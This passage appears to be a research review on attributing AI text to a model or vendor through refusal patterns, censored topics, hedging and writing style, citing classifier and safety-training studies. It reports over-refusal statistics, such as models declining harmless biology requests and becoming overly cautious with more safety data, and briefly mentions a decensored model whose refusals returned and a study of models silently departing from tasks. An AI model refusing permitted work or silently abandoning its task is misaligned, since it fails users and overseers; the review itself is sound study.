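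The Chinese models also treated types of activity differently, refusing 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused to help organise support for the government more often (53.7%) than to help criticise it (41.7%). Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors are more concerned about collective action than about criticism. The American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 15.0% of requests to organise and 0.5% of requests to express an opinion.

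Average refusal rates were much less useful than these contrasts. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider on the political ones. They reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in all 70 possible ways. About a quarter of these reassignments produced a difference at least as large, so the result could easily be due to chance. The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

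Counting only open refusals also misses part of the pattern. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels, but only 2% of those in English. Some of the models in Pan and Xu's study gave false answers instead. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

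Russian models, like Chinese ones, avoid recognisable subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused a very high share of questions about political figures when the questions were in Russian. A model's country of origin also affects what it says when it does answer. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that how favourably the models described them varied with the models' region of origin. Among Chinese models, those aimed at domestic users also differed from those aimed at international users.

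### Mapping what a model avoids

A fixed list of questions finds only the restrictions that its writers thought of. It may also fail to distinguish censorship specific to one country from restrictions applied worldwide. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in itself, so refusing them was not evidence of Chinese censorship.

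They built a better set of prompts for DeepSeek's R1. They started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects. They then collected related questions from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o, removed those that any of three American models treated as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 prompts.

R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these. It answered the other 97.3% with stock praise of China or its government's position. In both kinds of reply, R1 skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first, which gives an investigator a second sign to look for.

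Naseh and colleagues chose these prompts because they separate R1 from three American models, but other Chinese models may respond just as R1 does. R1-like responses are therefore good evidence against the three American models and much weaker evidence for R1 over its Chinese competitors.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, automated the search for subjects a model avoids. Their program gets a model to list sensitive subjects, checks which ones the model refuses to help with, and uses those to prompt further lists. They tested it on Tulu 3, whose safety data is public, so they knew its developers had trained it to avoid 36 topics. The program found 31 of them according to the paper's summary, or 30 according to its detailed results. Asking the model directly what it avoided found 28. Asking directly did much worse on a version of R1,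 where it missed the politically sensitive subjects that the program found.

DeepSeek made that version of R1 by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B further. Rager and colleagues also mapped the subjects Llama itself avoids, and found that only DeepSeek's version avoided those sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The subjects a model avoids can therefore point to the last company that trained it, even when another company built most of it.

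Sometimes the subjects a model avoids point to its original developer, even after another company has retrained it. The American company Perplexity retrained this DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship, released it as R1-1776, and reported that it passed a fixed test. Rager and colleagues also found no such censorship in the full model. But when they ran a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it again gave refusals in line with the Party's positions.

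This is the closest thing to a documented case of an avoided subject revealing which model a product uses. But Perplexity had never hidden the model's origin, so the refusals confirmed something already public. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China may unknowingly pass on censorship when they build on Chinese models. In their example of how a user might stumble on this censorship, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

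### Who did the refusing?

R1's censorship persisted when people ran a downloaded copy on their own machines, without any company's filter. Naseh and colleagues could therefore show that the restrictions were in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Most studies reach a model through its developer's service, where filters, hidden instructions and the model itself can all cause a refusal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chinese restrictions as working through both training and filters on the service.

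How a model is accessed can change the result considerably. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the full R1 through DeepSeek's official interface and found few open refusals, unlike an earlier study of smaller models derived from R1. The paper suggests that the difference in models, and perhaps looser filtering on the official interface, explains the gap. R1's answers were still censored, because they omitted material that appeared in its reasoning.

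The same question applies to Anthropic's refusals in the biology study. Of the 2,223 strict refusals from Claude models, 2,218 (99.8%) carried the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect comes from the access path, meaning the model together with everything Anthropic places around it. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the 99.8% is weaker support than it appears, because their procedure automatically gave that code to any reply that a content filter had blocked. They report that most of Claude's refusals in a follow-up test were such blocks. The figure therefore doesn't show that Claude itself kept giving the same reason.

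That follow-up provides better evidence. Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 of the requests on five models with four set-ups: no system prompt, a prompt giving the model the role of a senior researcher, one identifying the user as a qualified scientist, and one telling the model to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the requests under the first three set-ups and 86.7% under the last. Mistral Large 3's refusal rate went from 0% to 35.6%. Opus 4.7's stayed between 94.4% and 100%, and Sonnet 4.6's between 80.6% and 87.2%.

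Opus had almost no room to become more cautious, so its stability proves little. Sonnet had room, but it refused 41.7% of the requests about harmless proteins both with no system prompt and when told to refuse if in doubt. A model that read this instruction would probably have refused more, while a filter that checked only the user's request would not have been affected. But a system prompt that vouched for the user raised the refusal rate to 61.7%, so some part of the service did respond to the system prompt.

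A short instruction from the operator made Nova Pro, one of the least cautious models in the study, refuse more than Sonnet. Frequent refusals in an application may therefore result from the operator's instructions and be no help in identifying the model or its developer.

Some service-level refusals are easy to recognise because they return no text. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 9.5% of 200 harmful requests ended this way for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and 3% did for Claude Opus 4.6. None did for the models with downloadable weights, from Meta and Alibaba. An empty reply marked as a safety block is therefore more likely to come from some services than others.

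An error message can reveal more than a worded refusal. Liu and colleagues encountered blocks with the code "data_inspection_failed" from the platform serving Qwen. That code could immediately identify the platform if an application showed it to the user. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* reports that GigaChat and YandexGPT returned errors or fixed, apparently handwritten messages, which suggests a filter around the model. In both cases, the evidence identifies the company running the service, which may not have trained the model.

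### The same name by two routes

Even within one service, refusals may vary with the route a request takes. In June 2026 an independent researcher sent 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview simultaneously through Google's own interface and through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models. The prompts and visible settings were identical. Eleven AI graders judged the replies, and by their median verdict the system complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent through Google.

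A later test compared two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version of the model. The first route complied with 25 requests that the second did not, and the reverse never happened. Over twelve days, the share of replies through OpenRouter that explicitly accepted the request, a simpler measure of compliance, fell from 57% to 19% while the reported version stayed the same.

The test covered one model and 100 requests, with a system prompt that pressed the model to comply, so it cannot show how common such differences are. It also doesn't identify their cause. Switching off the filters that Google lets customers control made no difference, but hidden instructions, other settings or different weights remain possible explanations. The researcher also could not check the route labels, which came from OpenRouter.

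The result still affects how widely other findings apply. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* collected its replies through OpenRouter, so its 9.5% figure for Gemini may not hold for Google's own interface. With a closed model such as Gemini or Claude, an investigator can match a pattern of refusals only to a service reached by a particular route in a particular week. Attributing the pattern to the model's weights requires running the model outside that service, which outsiders can do only if the developer has released it.

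## Does hedging identify a model?

In practice, hedging is a poor guide to who wrote a text, even though many texts contain some caution and most contain no refusal. This is partly because the word "hedging" covers four habits with different causes.

| Kind of hedging | Example | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a fact | "The bridge probably opened in 1932." | Human prose in the base model's data, then training for accuracy |
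| Safety caveat | "Ask a pharmacist before combining these." | Safety training |
| Balance on a disputed question | "Supporters point to jobs, and critics to cost." | Human prose, plus the developer's policy on disputed subjects |
| Declining for lack of knowledge | "I have no reliable information about her." | Training for accuracy, which some developers count as safety work |

Safety caveats are the most direct product of safety training. Doubt about facts is already common in the text that base models learn from, and newspapers balanced opposing views before chatbots existed. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is a borderline case. OpenAI (2025), reporting on tests of its own and Anthropic's models, counts preventing false claims as part of safety testing, but a developer could teach the same habit to make a product more accurate. Since these habits often need different training,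 a model can be cautious in one way but not another.

### Firm refusals, qualified help

The results of two studies on how much models hedge seem to conflict. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found no hedges in any of its 16 models' refusals, while Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models often gave partial help with risky biology requests and added caveats.

In the first study, a hedge meant wording that makes the refusal itself less certain, such as "I may not be able to do it". People often soften refusals this way, so a hedged refusal would be some evidence of a human writer. Hedging can't help distinguish vendors, because their models are all equally likely to refuse without a hedge.

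The count of zero hedges is slightly less certain than it looks, because coders were instructed to leave a feature out whenever they were unsure. The two human coders also found no hedges in the 77 refusals used to check the labels, so nobody could test whether GPT-5.5, which labelled the full set, would recognise one. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked a hedge in one refusal where the human coders had found none. Still, with none found by the human coders in 77 refusals, the true rate is probably below 4%.

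That count excluded partial answers, because the researchers looked for hedges only in full refusals. Weidener and colleagues counted partial answers separately, defining them as replies that address the task but omit something substantive and add explicit caveats. The nine models they tested refused fewer than half of the requests about toxins and tightly controlled organisms, and gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them.

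The requests differed too, since most of those in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* were plainly harmful, whereas the biology requests had a plausible research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partially answered 64.3% of the biology requests in the most dangerous group and refused only 17%. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim and no research context, and Gemini refused those 96% of the time. Whether a model refuses firmly or qualifies its help can therefore depend on how obvious the harm is.

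Models from one developer differ widely in how often they give partial answers to the most dangerous group of requests:

| Developer | More partial answers | Fewer partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 64.3% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1, 36.2% | DeepSeek V3.2, 11.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini, 21.3% | GPT-5.5, 6.8% |

A partial answer is thus better evidence of the version than of the vendor, but it is not strong evidence of the version either. If all 19 models in the study were equally likely beforehand, one partial answer would raise the probability of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5% to 26%. It would count heavily against the Claude models, but only because they refused every request in this group.

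Most of these caveats may not come from safety training. The judges recorded a reason for each reply, and they chose safety policy, misuse or biological risk for only 175 of the nine models' 540 partial answers (32.4%). Other available labels included a claimed lack of ability, missing information and general uncertainty. By the study's own labels, about two-thirds of the partial answers lacked an acknowledgement of risk, although Weidener and colleagues describe the pattern as practical help combined with such an acknowledgement.

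If concern about danger produced most of the caveats, they should also be more common when the target is more dangerous. Among replies that were neither open refusals nor empty, partial answers and deflections made up between 22% and 26% at all three levels of risk. This comparison is rough because the most cautious models refuse more often at the higher levels, which excludes more of their replies.

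### Declining to guess

Vendors have differed more clearly in how often their models decline factual questions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI's tests included questions about real people and obscure facts, with web search off. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions. They declined questions about people almost ten times as often as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did. When asked for a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her, while o3 wrote a detailed biography, which OpenAI cited as an example of a correct answer.

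Someone trying to tell o3 from one of these Claude models could therefore have treated a declined question about a person as evidence favouring Claude by nearly 10 to 1. But the Claude models' refusal rates varied widely by subject. Both declined 33% of history questions, while Opus 4 declined 62% of music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%.

Some of these refusals were closer to safety caveats than to admissions of ignorance. When OpenAI asked where a well-known Indian YouTuber had married, Opus 4 named a palace, but Sonnet 4 replied that sharing the answer would not be appropriate. OpenAI notes that current models do extremely well on such questions when they can search the web, so the difference might not appear in an application with search.

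Newer figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests which ignore wrong answers encourage developers to train models to attempt every question. The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

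hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A low rate means that a model usually declines to answer when it doesn't know the right answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

The next table converts the published scores into shares of all questions, because an investigator sees answers and non-answers, not hallucination rates. "Held back" includes partial answers, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The May figures come from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a second-hand compilation of Artificial Analysis's data.

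| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original, May 2026 | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original, May 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original, May 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

In May, Claude Opus 4.7 admitted ignorance between 5 and 6 times as often as GPT-5.5, which fits the pattern from 2025. On the current version, Google's model does so roughly 4 times as often as Anthropic's, so someone who had learned to recognise Claude by this habit would now probably mistake Google's model for it.

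The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Fable and Opus are also separate product lines, so the table doesn't show a change within one model. But the new questions can't fully explain Google's shift. About a month before Artificial Analysis announced the new version of the test, its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Less than a year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* had reported that Google's model led the ranking because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high.

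The developer with the lowest hallucination rate has changed several times. Claude models had the lowest rates in an early version of the ranking. xAI's Grok 4.20 was lowest in a later version, at 17%, and a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, was lowest in another, at 1%. Developers can evidently change this rate from one release to the next.

### Does AI text hedge more than human text?

The limited evidence doesn't show that AI text is much more cautious than human writing, a difference that could help to tell them apart. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that AI text contains fewer words such as "might" and fewer markers of how sure the writer is. However, it relies on work from 2023, which covered models that developers have long since replaced.

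Research abstracts offer more recent but less direct evidence. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined how their wording changed around the public release of ChatGPT. Hedging declined in abstracts on AI, statistics and quantitative biology from the preprint server arXiv, but increased in medical abstracts from another server, medRxiv, where words expressing certainty also became more common. Many of these abstracts probably mix human and AI wording in unknown proportions, so the trends can't show how much people or AI models hedge. They do count against the idea that AI makes scientific writing more cautious in every field, or less cautious in every field.

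Newer models may also hedge less than older ones. The forum post *Sophistication disinhibition relationship in language models* reports this based on scores from three AI judges, but the evidence is weak because the post's author first noticed the pattern in charts.

A medical document may combine writing by AI and by a clinician. Since late 2023, University of California Health has piloted software that drafts clinical notes, which clinicians then revise. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares the drafts with the finished notes. This is the right way to study the question because both versions of a note cover the same subject. But if a reader has only the finished note, a cautious phrase could have come from either the software or the doctor.

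None of these comparisons measures safety caveats separately. They mostly count expressions of doubt, so they don't show whether unrequested warnings are more common in AI text.

### A careful scientist and a careful lawyer

Counting hedges usually means searching for words on a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "may", "might", "could", "perhaps", "likely" and "appear". The list was built for models' explanations of moral judgements, where those words normally express doubt. Such a list can't identify AI, because the same words can serve other purposes in other kinds of writing.

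A medical researcher might write, "The treatment may reduce relapse, but the effect appears smaller in older patients and could be due to chance." That sentence has three hedges in 19 words. If the trial was small, all three are good scientific practice, because removing them would make the sentence less accurate.

A lawyer might write in a lease that "the tenant may end this agreement on thirty days' notice". The list of hedging words includes "may", but here the word grants permission. In a letter of advice, the same lawyer might write that a court "could" refuse to enforce a clause, because nobody can be sure how a court will rule. A reader who treated these words as signs of AI would wrongly suspect both documents.

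A reader who judges a medical abstract by hedging rates from a mixed collection of texts can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of AI texts and 20% of human texts in the collection are heavily hedged. Heavy hedging then multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 1.5. For a medical abstract, though, both rates have to come from medical abstracts. If those rates were 50% for AI and 60% for researchers, heavy hedging would instead multiply the odds of human authorship by 1.2.

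Which claims a writer hedges may be more informative than how often the writer hedges. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes wording that marks real doubt from hesitancy that is only performed, and notes that work on detecting hedges has not separated the two. Someone who knows the subject could check whether a text hedges its weakest claims. In the researcher's sentence, the hedge in "appears smaller in older patients" would be justified if the trial had included few older patients. A text that uses "may" for well-established facts would fail this check, but so would the work of many nervous human writers.

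## How much of a model's recognisable style comes from safety training?

Refusals, avoided subjects and hedges give an investigator limited help, and most texts contain few of them. Yet a classifier can identify the vendor with high accuracy from ordinary answers about cooking or history. Experiments show that much of this style comes from post-training, but no published experiment appears to have measured how much comes from safety training in particular.

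### Telling five assistants apart

Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 between November 2024 and February 2025. The prompts came from UltraChat, a large collection of machine-written conversations on everyday subjects. One prompt was about which cheese could replace Brie in a beef recipe. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each assistant and tested it on another 1,000 from each.

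The classifier was a language model adapted to identify which of five assistants wrote an answer, using up to the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). It reached 97.1% accuracy, and results didn't improve much after about 256 tokens. The first token alone was enough for about 50% accuracy, because the assistants tend to open their answers differently.

Sun and colleagues also found the pattern on other kinds of prompt, using four smaller models with downloadable weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. A classifier trained on the models' UltraChat answers correctly identified which model wrote 92.4% of their answers to real users' requests, compared with 96.3% of new UltraChat answers. Asking the models for one short paragraph lowered accuracy only to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

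All of these are closed-set results. To measure which models resemble each other, Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five assistants, trained a classifier on five of the six models at a time, and tested it on answers from the one left out. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4 when each of those models was left out. A classifier may therefore assign most of the answers from a new company's model to one model it already knows, and that consistency could be mistaken for evidence that the attribution is correct.

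Developers have since replaced all five assistants, and the research from 2026 does not repeat the test exactly. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied Sun and colleagues' method to academic writing by older and newer models, and found signs that the differences between models are narrowing. It used a classifier based on BERT, an older language model. In the original study, a BERT classifier scored 91.1% and the best classifier scored 97.1%, so a stronger classifier might still separate the newer models well. A model's habits may also show less in academic prose than in chat.

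*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examined what models write when nobody gives them a subject. A simple classifier identified the model's family 80.4% of the time and the individual model 49.6% of the time. Every family except DeepSeek favoured creative writing. Qwen models also produced many multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because they had trained on many textbooks and exams.

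Identifying a text's author may no longer require a purpose-built classifier. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models can do it from a single text, whether the author is a human or an AI.

### Words, layout and content

To find out what their classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from the answers, then trained and tested a new classifier on the altered texts. If accuracy stays high, the missing information was not essential.

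| What the classifier received | Five assistants | Four smaller tuned models | Their four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, no punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
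| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Accuracy was still 88.9% after the words were shuffled, which destroys grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary. Much of the signal therefore comes from which words a model uses and how often. A much simpler program that only weighed single words and pairs of words still reached 85.5% on the five assistants. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less than the others did. Common words like these also distinguished Hamilton from Madison.

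For the formatting test, Sun and colleagues replaced all the prose with "xxx" and kept only the headings, lists, bold and italic type, and code blocks. The classifier still identified the assistant 73.1% of the time. Claude often used no headings or bold type, whereas ChatGPT put key points in bold and titles in headings.

GPT-4o mini paraphrased, translated or summarised the answers in its own words, so the classifiers had to rely on what remained of the originals, such as which points an answer covered and in how much detail. They were nearly as accurate on paraphrases and translations as on the original text, but much less accurate on summaries, which leave out most of the detail. Paraphrasing might still work as a disguise, because these classifiers had trained on thousands of texts from the same paraphraser. An investigator who has trained a classifier only on original answers might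 do much worse.

None of these traits is obviously related to refusing. Sun and colleagues also had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini each describe how ChatGPT's answers differed from Claude's. Of the four judges, only Claude called Claude's answers cautious, and it linked that caution to the limits of the source material, not to danger. The researchers told the judges to focus on tone, word choice, openings, formatting and content, so the judges may have overlooked an occasional safety warning. But a habit that appears in only a few answers could not produce 97.1% accuracy across a thousand ordinary answers from each assistant.

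### How post-training changes the style

Sun and colleagues could tell four tuned models apart with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the base models they came from. This suggests that post-training gives each developer's model a more distinctive style, but differences in how the models were tested may explain some of the gap. The tuned models answered UltraChat prompts and always chose the most probable next token, while the base models continued passages from web pages and chose tokens with some randomness.

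Almost all of the gain came from one pair of models, Llama and Qwen. Their base versions wrote alike, and a classifier told them apart only 81.7% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the tuned versions. The other five pairs gained at most 1.6 percentage points, because a classifier could already tell their base versions apart at least 95.7% of the time. Most of what distinguished these developers' models could therefore have been present before post-training.

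Comparing a base model with its own tuned version removes the differences between developers. Sun and colleagues' 96.8% accuracy on the two versions of Qwen comes from such a comparison, though different prompts could again account for part of it. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, controlled for this better by having base and tuned models continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. The tuned versions' text looked more like AI writing to most detectors. The difference was smaller but still present in a check on three pairs of models where both versions received exactly the same raw text.

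Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues give stronger evidence of cause because they changed the training itself. In one, they trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so about four-fifths of the classifier's advantage over guessing disappeared.

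The other experiment started from a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B. One copy was trained on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, with prompts drawn from the same collection. A classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, so the difference in the answers was enough to give copies of the same model clearly different styles.

The answers a model is trained on can erase most of a difference between two base models, or create one where there was none. A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up its refusals.

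### Differences that no developer chose

Models can be distinguishable even when they have the same training data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) began with six publicly available base models from different developers, which a classifier identified correctly 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They then trained their own base models from scratch on one set of web pages and removed the differences between them one by one.

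Each comparison in the table involves three models, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| The only intended difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size of the model (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) | 49.4% |
| Random seed (sets both the starting values and the order of the data) | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a setting that holds the model's numbers down) | 43.0% |
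| Starting values alone | 39.9% |

Changing only the order of the training data also left a detectable trace. A classifier that counted words told models apart more accurately when they differed in data order than when they differed in starting values. This is probably because each training step builds on the ones before it, so models trained on the same pages in a different order end up with slightly different word frequencies.

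The effect reappeared on a smaller scale when Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned a finished base model on instructions and answers. Three copies trained on the same examples in different orders could be told apart 40.3% of the time, compared with 40.8% for three different base models trained on the same examples in the same order.

These accidental traces are much too weak to identify the source of a single text. In the comparison of sizes, the classifier needed a million training texts per model to reach 55.6%. Differences due to starting values and data order also shrank as Suzuki and colleagues extended pretraining from 10 billion to a trillion tokens. But the traces matter when explaining a model's style. If two versions of a model write differently, the cause may be a deliberate change in the training data, or just that they came from separate runs.

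### An effect of post-training is not an effect of safety training

Sun and colleagues' training experiments changed the whole set of answers a model learned from. The model learns from those answers to follow instructions, to be thorough or brief, to use headings, to sound friendly and, occasionally, to decline. A resulting change in style shows that the set as a whole matters, but not how much any one part of it contributed.

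Anand and colleagues say the style they measured could come from instruction data, the standard for preferring one answer over another, safety policies, formatting conventions, or the template that marks whose turn it is in a chat. They conclude that finding the cause would require training the same base model several times, changing one of these factors each time.

Anand and colleagues compared the stages of post-training for two open model families, Tulu and Olmo. They calculated the average difference between a tuned model's internal activity and its base model's, and removed that component while the tuned model wrote. For Tulu after supervised fine-tuning, this lowered one detector's rate of flagging text as AI-written by 51 to 59 percentage points for essays, fiction and scientific abstracts. After the later stages, removing the component had little or no effect on those kinds of text.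 They take this as a sign that supervised fine-tuning contributes most to the style.

The evidence is mixed. In Olmo, removing the component after supervised fine-tuning usually made detection slightly more likely. The test also measures how easily one intervention removes the style, not how much of the style each stage added. Even locating the style in one stage would not show how much of it comes from safety training, because safety training is not a separate stage.

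Safety training may contribute only a little to a model's recognisable style. Lessons about weapons or self-harm seem unlikely to change how often a model writes "overall" in an answer about cheese, and safety prompts were only a small share of Olmo 3's training data. But Olmo 3's safety examples apparently taught it how to chat as well as what to decline. So if a developer's safety answers have a distinctive tone, training on them could spread that tone to unrelated subjects.

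### The missing experiment

A test that varies only the safety data could run as follows:

1. Take one base model and give it a complete course of post-training, including safety data. Repeat this several times with different random seeds.
2. Do the same without the safety data, replacing it with an equal number of ordinary examples so that the amount of training stays the same.
3. Ask every copy the same ordinary questions, none of which would call for a refusal or a warning.
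4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on copies that it did not see in training.

The repeated runs are necessary because of what Suzuki and colleagues found. With only one copy of each kind of model, a classifier could succeed by recognising chance features of one training run. If it can also separate the groups when tested on copies from new runs, the safety data has changed how the model writes about other subjects. If it does no better than guessing, the safety data has left no mark that this classifier can find in ordinary text.

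This design would show whether safety training leaves a general mark, but not whether that mark identifies the vendor. To test that, the two groups would have to learn from different companies' safety data.

### How close researchers have come

The closest published experiment is in *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on its full mix of examples, then repeated the supervised fine-tuning without the safety datasets. The model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its chat score, on AlpacaEval 2, stayed at 12.4, and its average on the eleven non-safety tests slipped from 57.1 to 56.5. The team calls the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it affects little besides safety.

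This result is compatible with the Olmo 3 result, although the two look opposite. The Olmo 3 team added safety examples to a set that consisted only of reasoning problems, so the model had few other examples of conversation to learn from. Tulu 3's mix already had plenty of real conversations, and removing one large collection of them lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5. Safety examples may therefore shape a model's general manner only when little else does, and a commercial assistant probably learns from a great deal of other conversation.

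However, two models can earn the same score with different vocabulary and layout, so an unchanged score does not show that the style stayed the same. The copy trained without safety datasets still scored 74.7, so it had learned some safety behaviour from other sources. Some of its caution may have come from the base model or from refusals in the ordinary conversations.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) deals with that problem by filtering all of the Tulu 3 data. An AI judge checked each answer for any sign of refusal, moderation or deliberate softening, and the filter kept only examples that the judge confidently labelled as free of these. The training settings and number of steps stayed the same, so the filtered model can be compared fairly with the original. Answers that were merely polite or cautious in tone could stay, which makes sense if the aim is to remove safety behaviour but keep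 general manners. The paper uses its models to study whether alignment training makes a model silently depart from its assigned task, not whether the model's style is recognisable.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six versions of its model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the safety data, and compared them on automatic scores for safety and helpfulness. A series like that would be well suited to attribution research. If safety data changes ordinary writing, a classifier's accuracy at telling a version from the 0% version should rise steadily with the share of safety data.

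*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared models trained on general instructions plus 0, 500 or 2,000 safety examples. Adding some safety data reduced harmful answers without hurting general ability, but adding too much made the models overly cautious with harmless requests, at least those that resembled harmful ones.

OpenAI has compared two kinds of safety training directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two versions of a reasoning model with the same architecture, the same pretraining data and the same remaining post-training. One version learned when to comply and when to refuse. The other learned to help as far as policy allowed, with a reward that multiplied two scores between 0 and 1:

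reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous answer gets no reward under this rule, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little, so the model does better if it explains why it refused and suggests something else.

Yuan and colleagues tested the two versions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects. On malicious prompts, the second version's safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 includes bare refusals and 3 includes answers with useful alternatives. The gain was small on harmless prompts. OpenAI used the new method for GPT-5, which may help explain why GPT-5.3 offers other help in its refusals far more often than GPT-4o.

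This is good evidence that the type of safety training changes how a model handles sensitive requests, but weak evidence about ordinary text, because even the harmless prompts came from a sample of safety-related ones. The graders scored safety and helpfulness, and did not check whether anyone could tell the two versions apart by their wording.

A base model may not be a neutral starting point for such experiments either. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) builds safety lessons into pretraining by rewriting unsafe web text in an educational style and adding refusals and moral instruction. Adding these data step by step made the model harder to misuse, even after later training on harmless mathematics problems. If a developer works this way, removing the safety data from post-training leaves part of the safety training in place. The study measured only safety, so it is unknown whether the rewritten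 text also gave the model a recognisable style.

Outside researchers could now run a first version of the missing experiment with modest computing resources. Ai2 has published both the ordinary copy of Tulu 3 and one trained without safety datasets, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data*. Researchers could ask both the same harmless questions and train a classifier to tell their answers apart. If it succeeded, the difference might still be due to chance variation between the two training runs, so they would need to train a few more copies to check.

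Failing to tell the two copies apart would not show that safety training has little effect on ordinary text in other companies' models. GPT-4o wrote answers for some of Tulu 3's safety prompts and many of its ordinary ones, so both copies learned from much the same writer. The effect could be larger at a company where a different team or model writes the safety answers.

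## Does alignment make AI text easier to tell from human writing?

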